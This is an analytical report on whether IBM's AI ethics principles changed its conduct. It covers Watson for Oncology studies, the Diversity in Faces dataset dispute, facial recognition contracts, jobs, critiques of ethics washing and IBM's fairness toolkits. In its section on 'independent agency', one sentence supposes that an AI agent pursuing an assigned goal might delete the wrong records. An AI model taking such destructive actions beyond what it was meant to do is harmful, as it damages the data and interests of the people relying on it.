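The panel found both treatments acceptable in 219 pairs (70 percent). It rejected Watson's choice in 75 pairs (24 percent) and the clinicians' in 47 (15 percent). The difference was widest in lung cancer, where the panel rejected only Watson's treatment in 19 of 88 pairs and only the clinicians' in four.

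Bevacizumab appears again in the panel's notes on two lung cancer patients. The panel rejected Watson's combination of chemotherapy and bevacizumab for one patient because of the risk of bleeding and the cost. It accepted the same combination for the other, who was 70, and rejected the hospital's own choice of radiation alone.

These results support IBM's claim that Watson could assist a doctor, but they are also evidence against following its advice unchecked. However, IBM paid for the study and employed several of its authors. "Acceptable" meant consistent with the hospital's own practice. The researchers left out cases in which Watson's suggestions were unavailable in Thailand, and they did not measure whether patients did better.

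Results elsewhere varied widely. *Leveraging artificial intelligence to support surgical oncology multidisciplinary team decision-making* (Wu, Aseem and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 26 studies of Watson for Oncology and found agreement with doctors ranging from 23.2 to 95.83 percent. An Indian study of 638 breast cancer patients found 93 percent agreement, though a third of those matches were with Watson's second-tier options. In South Korea, agreement on advanced colorectal cancer fell from 64.2 to 20.3 percent after health insurance began to cover newer biological drugs, because Watson kept recommending the older ones. A Danish hospital found agreement of about 33 percent and decided against buying the system.

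IBM responded to complaints about local practice by saying that hospitals could customise Watson. Some did, but the manager of Bumrungrad's programme said his doctors saw little point in getting back the guidance they had just entered. He thought the customised system was far more useful at a hospital in Mongolia's capital that had no cancer specialists, where doctors followed Watson almost every time. Patients there may well have received better care than before, but IBM's assurance that Watson only augments human judgment means less where nobody has the training to overrule it.

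### Data from people who were not IBM's clients

IBM's promise about data ownership protects companies that sign contracts with IBM. In its leaflet on the 2018 principles, IBM quoted Rometty saying that society judges companies by whether they are "trusted stewards of other people's data". Two disputes showed that the ownership principle offered little to those other people.

In January 2019 IBM released Diversity in Faces, a research dataset meant to make face recognition fairer. In *Diversity in Faces*, Merler, Ratha and colleagues (2019) noted that the best-known earlier collection was 77 percent male, and that light-skinned faces made up more than 80 percent of most collections they examined. Systems trained on such pictures tend to make more mistakes with women and people with darker skin.

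Merler and colleagues at IBM began with a public list of 100 million images from the photo-sharing site Flickr. Their software checked that each photo was still online and carried a Creative Commons licence, which allows others to reuse it on stated terms. It then looked for faces and discarded any that were too small, blurred or turned away from the camera. For the roughly one million that remained, it calculated ten sets of measurements, including distances between facial features, skin colour, and estimated age and gender. The team did not select photos to balance these traits and acknowledged that the collection was not fully balanced.

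None of these steps involved asking the people in the pictures. Many learned of the dataset only in March 2019, when NBC News reported on it and built a tool for finding a user's photos in it. Jessamyn West, a librarian in Vermont, found pictures of herself and of a friend's family. In CBS News' *If Your Image Is Online, It Might Be Training Facial-Recognition AI*, she said she would have felt differently "if anybody had asked at all". To get her pictures removed, she had to email IBM and let it use her Flickr name to find them.

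IBM defended the project in Axios' *IBM trained facial recognition using Flickr images* (2019), saying that the dataset was for research and not commercial use, that only verified researchers could have it, and that anyone could opt out. The Creative Commons licences were genuine, but they were granted by the photographers, not the people photographed, and the head of Creative Commons said the licences were not designed to protect privacy. IBM did not break its principles, because they included no commitments to the people in the photos.

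Illinois law did give them some protection, since it requires consent before a company collects biometric data. Two residents sued IBM, and in their *Second Amended Class Action Complaint* (2020) they argued that the geometry of a face identifies a person. A federal judge let most of the case go ahead, as Biometric Update's *Six of eight claims in IBM biometric data privacy suit upheld* reported. Both sides later agreed to end it, according to Inside Privacy's *What the Diversity in Faces Litigation Means for Biometric Technologies*, so no court decided whether IBM had broken the law. Microsoft, Amazon and Google won similar suits over the same dataset, largely because the events had too little connection with Illinois.

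The second dispute was about location data from the Weather Channel's app, which IBM had bought in 2015. Meyer (2019), in *L.A. Sues IBM’s Weather Company over ‘Deceptive’ Weather Channel App*, reported that the Los Angeles city attorney accused IBM's subsidiary of secretly collecting users' data for purposes such as targeted marketing and analysis for hedge funds. In August 2020 the company settled by agreeing to change what it told users about tracking, but it could still use location for the app's services and for advertising. Proskauer's *Eclipsed by Evolving Law, Policy and Technology* (2020) criticised the settlement for not addressing the sharing of location data with third parties for other purposes, one of the main complaints.

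IBM told The Verge that the company had always been transparent about location data and that the claims were "baseless". The settlement did not establish whether that was true. The case has little to do with AI, but it is relevant because IBM was asking governments to regulate how other firms handled personal data.

### Facial recognition

Arvind Krishna succeeded Rometty as chief executive in April 2020. On 8 June, during the protests over the police killing of George Floyd, he wrote to members of Congress that IBM no longer offered general-purpose facial recognition or analysis software. He said IBM opposed the use of any technology for mass surveillance, racial profiling or violations of basic rights, and cited the company's principles. *How to Check Whether Your Flickr Photos Were Used for Facial Recognition* quotes his call for "a national dialogue" on whether the police should use facial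 recognition.

This is the clearest case of IBM giving up a product for reasons it linked to its principles. The ethics board's role is less certain. The board had already turned away the client who wanted cameras to detect fevers and face coverings, so it was considering the same technology in the same months, but Krishna did not mention it in his letter.

The term "general-purpose" proved to be an important qualification in IBM's 2020 commitment. In August 2023 Liberty Investigates, a British journalism unit, reported that IBM had a £54.7 million contract with the UK Home Office for a biometrics platform that would include face matching for immigration officials and the police. IBM replied that the platform was consistent with the commitment. It said the system compared suspects with a database of fingerprints and photographs, was not used for mass surveillance, and could not take in video,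 which is normally needed to pick faces out of a crowd.

IBM can reasonably argue that it kept to the wording of the letter, because a custom system for one government department is not a general-purpose product, and matching a suspect's photograph is different from scanning a street. But Krishna had also questioned whether police should use the technology at all, and IBM agreed to help one country's police use it before any debate had settled that question.

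### Jobs at IBM

According to Fortune (2017), Rometty acknowledged at Davos that automation might wholly replace some professions, though at most of IBM's business partners "it will not be man or machine". In its simpler 2018 principles, IBM said that AI should augment human intelligence, not replace it.

In May 2023 Krishna told Bloomberg that IBM would slow or suspend hiring for back-office work such as human resources. About 26,000 employees had jobs that did not involve customers, and he said he could easily see AI and automation replacing 30 percent of those roles, or roughly 7,800 jobs, over five years. He used the word "replaced", although he was describing positions that IBM would leave unfilled as people left, not dismissals.

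Two years later he told The Wall Street Journal that AI had taken over the work of a couple of hundred human-resources staff. He added that IBM's total employment had risen because the savings paid for more programmers and salespeople. In November 2025 the company announced job cuts affecting a low single-digit percentage of its workforce, which it described as part of a shift towards software. In February 2026 IBM's head of human resources, Nickle LaMoreaux, said the company would triple entry-level hiring in the United States that year, including for jobs that people expected AI to do. IBM had rewritten those jobs so that junior developers, for example, would spend less time on routine coding and more with customers.

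IBM argues that AI changes the mix of jobs without shrinking the company. That may be true, and the hiring plan is evidence for it. But this does little to help a human-resources clerk whose job is gone, since the new jobs need different skills. IBM's principle is about human intelligence in general, so the company can satisfy it while replacing particular people.

### The forecast about "independent agency"

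IBM had some reasoning behind its 2017 forecast that cognitive systems would not realistically attain consciousness or independent agency. In an October 2016 interview published in Outlook Business' *IBM's Big Bet on Cognitive Intelligence*, Rometty said that fears of superintelligent machines came mostly from talk of unsupervised learning, in which a system learns from data that nobody has labelled. She said that nobody had solved unsupervised learning, and that Watson depended on people to train it and could not just be given data and told to "be a doctor".

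That was a fair description of Watson for Oncology, as the bladder cancer session showed, but it soon stopped fitting newer AI systems. Developers now train language models first to predict what comes next in enormous amounts of unlabelled text, then refine them with human examples and feedback. A user can give the resulting model a role or a goal in a sentence.

AI agents are built on such models. An agent takes a goal, chooses the steps, operates other software to carry them out and tries something else when a step fails. By 2026, companies use agents to write and test software and to handle office work, sometimes for hours without a person approving each action. IBM sells watsonx Orchestrate, which customers use to build and run agents for tasks in human resources, sales and purchasing. IBM also uses agents in its own human resources department.

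Whether this refutes the forecast depends on what "independent" means. If it means choosing and taking actions without step-by-step direction, the forecast was wrong within a decade, and IBM's own products are among the counterexamples. If it means having ultimate goals that no person supplied, IBM can still defend the forecast for most agents, since a user or a company normally sets the task. The first meaning is more useful to a customer, because an agent can delete the wrong records while pursuing its assigned goal.

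None of this bears on consciousness, for which researchers have no agreed test. That half of the forecast has not been refuted, but the success of agents doesn't support it either.

According to TechRepublic, Rometty also said at Davos that "the human needs to remain in control of the system". Watson for Oncology gave its recommendations to a doctor, who decided whether to follow them, whereas whoever installs an AI agent has to decide which of its actions need a person's approval.

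## Were the principles marketing, or did they change what IBM did?

"Ethics washing" means adopting the appearance of ethical conduct to improve a company's image or hold off regulation. Critics modelled the term on "greenwashing" and were applying it to AI by 2018, when companies and governments were publishing principles much like IBM's. The charge against IBM would be that its principles helped sell Watson and reassure legislators, but changed little else.

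### The charge against the industry

Wagner (2018) argued in *Ethics as an escape from regulation* that companies and governments were using ethics as an easy alternative to law. One of his examples was DeepMind, Google's AI unit, which had received the health data of 1.6 million people without a legal basis. A member of its ethics team repeatedly told a conference how ethically the company behaved, and blamed the British government for the scandal.

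Wagner proposed six minimum tests of a serious commitment. An organisation should involve outsiders early and regularly, accept independent external oversight, and explain openly how it reached its decisions. It should keep a stable list of standards that it can justify, say what happens when its commitments conflict with the law, and not offer ethics as a substitute for people's rights. Wagner did not apply the tests to IBM, but the company would have difficulty meeting several of them. IBM talks to many outside organisations, but none of them oversees its ethics board. The company has publicly explained one refusal, and it has reworded its principles twice since 2017 without giving reasons for most of what it dropped.

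*Principles alone cannot guarantee ethical AI* (Mittelstadt, 2019) cited a count of at least 84 sets of AI principles and noted that they closely resemble those of medical ethics. But doctors also share an aim, the patient's health, and have a legal duty to the patient. They have long-standing professional norms, tested ways of applying principles to cases, and bodies that can punish misconduct. AI developers had nothing comparable, and a company's main legal duty is to its shareholders. Without these safeguards, a word like "fairness" hides real disagreements, which developers settle as they see fit. Watson for Oncology involved both professions. The doctor using it owed a duty to the patient, while IBM had a contract with the hospital.

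Mittelstadt also warned that fear of damage to its reputation restrains a company only while the public is paying attention. IBM's record on facial recognition fits his warning. The company gave up its general-purpose product during the protests of 2020 and later took on face matching for the British government, though it sees no inconsistency between the two.

Bietti (2020), in *From Ethics Washing to Ethics Bashing*, accepted that ethics washing was growing but also criticised some of its opponents. By "ethics bashing" she meant reducing moral philosophy to ethics boards and public relations. On her view, a company's own motives for setting up a board do not settle whether the board reasons well.

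### Hart and Metzinger

Wagner, Mittelstadt and Bietti wrote about the industry or about technology policy in general, but Hart attacked IBM by name in *The Rickety Tripod of IBM's AI Ethics*. He criticized a talk that Rossi gave in 2017 at EmTech, a technology conference at MIT. She described AI that turns data into knowledge, reasons about it, decides and acts, and said that people need to align such systems with "the ethical values you think are suitable to a specific task".

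Hart, writing around 2020, accused her of three fallacies. One was that AI perceives, understands and can join a human team. Another was that programmers can put ethics into code and confirm it by watching how the system behaves. Hart drew on Kant to argue that ethics depends on motives, which machines don't have. He also asked whose values the machine would follow.

The first objection is weaker now, because Rossi's description fairly outlines the AI agents that IBM sells. The second matters less to the people affected than Hart supposed. A rejected job applicant wants to know whether the system treats women and men alike, and an auditor can measure that without deciding whether software has motives. Hart's question about values is much stronger, because Rossi's "you" could mean IBM, its client or the public. For Watson for Oncology, it meant a group of doctors at one New York hospital.

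Hart accused companies like IBM of using the word "ethics" as a marketing tool, but his evidence was a conference talk, and he did not examine any product or any decision by the ethics board. His conclusion that no AI system can be ethical in itself was also closer to Rossi's view than he realised. By 2021 she was saying that technology is neither ethical nor unethical.

Thomas Metzinger, a philosopher at the University of Mainz, sat with Rossi on the European Commission's expert group. Industry held 26 of the group's 52 seats, 23 through companies, including IBM, and three through lobby associations, according to Klöver and Fanta's *No red lines*. Only four members were experts in ethics. Metzinger and a fellow member from the online retailer Zalando had to define "red lines", things nobody in Europe should do with AI. They proposed several, including citizen scoring and the automated identification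 of people by their faces. Industry members pressed the group to delete the term, and it does not appear in the guidelines of April 2019.

Metzinger (2019) called the guidelines "strongly industry-dominated" in slides for the European Parliament. In a newspaper article excerpted in Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *Expert commentary*, he called them "deliberately vague" but also the best in the world on the subject.

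Metzinger's complaint is good evidence of industry's influence on the group, but not much evidence of IBM's. A consumer advocate in the group told Klöver and Fanta that the head of Digitaleurope, a lobby association, had made sure the red lines disappeared. Nobody in their article accuses Rossi or IBM of doing so. Industry was not behind every cut. Metzinger also wanted a section on long-term risks, including that AI might become independent or conscious, a possibility IBM had ruled out in 2017. Two academics threatened to leave the group unless that section was removed.

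### The toolkits

The best evidence that the principles were more than marketing comes from de Laat (2021), in *Companies Committed to Responsible AI*. He identified 24 AI companies that had committed themselves to principles and searched the web for what they had done to put them into practice. Fourteen had announced no new arrangements for governing AI, and half had produced no training materials or software. Google, Microsoft and IBM were far ahead of the rest, and de Laat concluded that the charge of mere ethics washing did not apply to them.

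De Laat based this largely on software that IBM, Google and Microsoft had written and mostly given away. Green and Lim list five free toolkits from IBM, and de Laat compared four of them with what Google and Microsoft offered.

| IBM toolkit | What it gives a developer | De Laat's comparison |
| --- | --- | --- |
| AI Fairness 360 | 70 measures of fairness and 10 methods of reducing bias | More developed than either rival's |
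| AI Explainability 360 | Eight algorithms for explaining a model or its outputs | Much broader than Google's; Microsoft's is also extensive |
| Adversarial Robustness Toolbox | Defences against attempts to trick or corrupt a model | IBM is the minor player in security and privacy |
| AI FactSheets 360 | A method of recording a system's data, tests and performance | Complements the rivals' templates |
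| Uncertainty Quantification 360 | Tests of how reliable a model's predictions are | Not covered |

One measure in AI Fairness 360, the statistical parity difference, subtracts the rate at which a system selects men from the rate at which it selects women. Suppose an employer's system screens 100 men and 100 women, and recommends 50 of the men and 30 of the women for interview. The difference is 0.30 − 0.50 = −0.20. Zero would mean equal rates, and the negative value means the system favours men.

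Now suppose that 60 of the men and 36 of the women were qualified, and that the system recommended 45 of those men and 27 of those women, which is 75 percent of each group. A second measure, the equal opportunity difference, compares only qualified people. Here it is zero, so the system is fair by this measure.

The software calculates both numbers correctly, but a person has to decide which one matters. If the employer judged "qualified" by years of unbroken employment, the second measure may hide a bias against women who took time off to raise children. Mittelstadt said the word "fairness" conceals this kind of disagreement. De Laat replies that the tools help people have the argument, because they turn a vague word into definitions people can compare.

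The toolkit can also correct the data before training. If the employer's past hiring records show the same pattern, with 50 of 100 men hired and 30 of 100 women, a method called reweighing gives each hired man a weight of 0.8 and each hired woman a weight of 1.33. Both groups then have a weighted total of 40 hires. The method adjusts the rejected applicants in the same way, so a model trained on the records no longer learns that men are more likely to be hired.

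These are real contributions, and a company interested only in appearances would have had little need to build them. But de Laat's standard is easy to meet, because he defined "mere" ethics washing as activity that produces nothing of value and aims to keep regulation away. A company could meet it by publishing useful software and still ignore its principles when a sale is at stake.

De Laat asked whether the new boards and committees had changed or stopped any projects, but could not tell because he had only what the companies published. He noted that SAP, Salesforce and DeepMind had set up advisory groups of outsiders as well as internal committees, while IBM, Google and Microsoft had not. He also cited research which found that developers mostly used explanation tools to check their own models, and that the people affected by the results did not yet receive explanations.

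He also doubted that companies would fill in their fact sheets completely, because they could leave out whatever they considered a trade secret. IBM's proposed fact sheet includes questions about training data. If IBM had completed and published one for Watson for Oncology, hospitals could have learned that doctors had invented the patients in its training data.

### The World Economic Forum's case study

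In September 2021 the World Economic Forum published *Responsible Use of Technology*, a case study of IBM written with the Markkula Center, an ethics institute at Santa Clara University. Green and Lim, one from each organisation, presented its lessons and praised IBM for training all its employees in "ethics by design", turning its principles into toolkits, and working with schools, universities and other outside bodies.

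The case study's stated purpose was to encourage other organisations to adopt similar methods. Green and Lim mention no biased system that IBM repaired and no project that it stopped. They write that "there might be ways to measure their successes and failures" in the future. They credit their charts to IBM. They attribute its outside partnerships to a wish to educate society and benefit the world, and don't consider that the partnerships might also help its sales or lobbying. IBM also takes part in several of the Forum's AI programmes. The case study is a useful guide to IBM's procedures, but it can't show whether they worked.

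IBM gave the study more weight, telling readers of a corporate report that the two organisations had "recognized IBM as an AI ethics leader". Notre Dame-IBM Technology Ethics Lab's *Recommended Reading* called the study "independent", though according to de Laat, IBM was funding the lab with $20 million over ten years. Metzinger had warned universities about such money, saying in Times Higher Education's *Big tech funding AI ethics research to ‘delay and avoid’ regulation* that technology companies paid for academic work on ethics to create an illusion of action. Nothing suggests that IBM dictated the lab's opinion, but the funding is relevant to judging it.

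Ganapini disclosed that she was working with a research team under Rossi. She praised IBM for taking the lead and added that companies can be fully trustworthy only where independent organisations oversee them and the law is clear.

### Precision regulation

In January 2020 IBM asked for legislation on AI, under the name "precision regulation". It would have had little reason to do this if it had wanted its principles to keep legislators away. According to De Laat, IBM proposed that lawmakers regulate particular uses of AI, with stricter rules for riskier ones. Governments would choose standards bodies to write the technical requirements, and would pay for test beds where civil-society groups could give their views.

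This can be read favourably as support for binding rules. The European Union's AI Act is broadly similar, as it bans some uses and requires checks on high-risk systems before they reach the market. IBM had moved a long way from its 2018 warning against over-regulation.

The less favourable reading rests on the details of IBM's plan. A company that met the approved standards could use its certificate as evidence that it had obeyed the law, an arrangement known as a safe harbour. Much would then depend on who wrote the standards, and technology companies usually supply many of the experts who write them. IBM also opposed blanket bans on technologies, arguing that they would deprive society of the benefits. De Laat counts IBM's plan among several that would soften regulation and give the state a smaller role.

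The timing supports this second reading to some extent. De Laat writes that IBM, Microsoft and Google came to accept regulation once they saw it was unavoidable, and the European Commission was already preparing rules for high-risk AI. By 2020, IBM probably did want a law, but one it could easily comply with. That is ordinary lobbying, and it does not fit the simple charge that companies use ethics to avoid law altogether. De Laat also finds no sign that company principles delayed regulation. His evidence is that public pressure for laws kept growing, but nobody knows how soon laws would have come if companies had promised nothing.

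### Judging a board from outside

A later paper, *How can we know if you are serious*, uses a 1971 theory of power inside organisations to tell a working ethics office from a symbolic one. In that theory, an office has power if it handles uncertainties that matter to the organisation, if others could not easily replace it, and if its work is so connected to that of other departments that closing it would quickly disrupt them. Investigators should therefore ask whether the office can refuse a project, whether it ever does, and whether other departments obey.

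IBM's board does fairly well on these questions. It can refuse projects, it turned down the client who wanted cameras to spot fevers, and its focal points connect it to every business unit. It is probably more than a symbol. But the paper also describes offices that have power and still fail because they have too few staff, give way when a deadline is close, or help to cover up misconduct. IBM has not published the information on budgets, staffing and the board's full record of decisions that would be needed to rule out these failures.

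No study from 2025 or 2026 appears to have measured whether IBM's AI Ethics Board changes what the company sells. Partnership on AI's *How IBM’s Responsible Technology Team Created Multiple Avenues for Employee Feedback* describes how IBM interviewed a select group of employees in 2025 about how they would like AI to be used in their jobs. The researchers spoke to IBM's senior leaders, and IBM is a founder of the partnership.

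The two sides therefore disagree mainly about what to conclude from tools and procedures when the decisions are hidden. De Laat counts the tools and procedures as first steps, and they do show that IBM spent money and expertise on the problems its principles name. Wagner does not consider a commitment serious until outsiders can see why the organisation decided as it did. His standard is better for judging conduct, because anyone can download AI Fairness 360 but cannot tell from it whether IBM ran it on a product before selling it, or what the board did if the result was bad.
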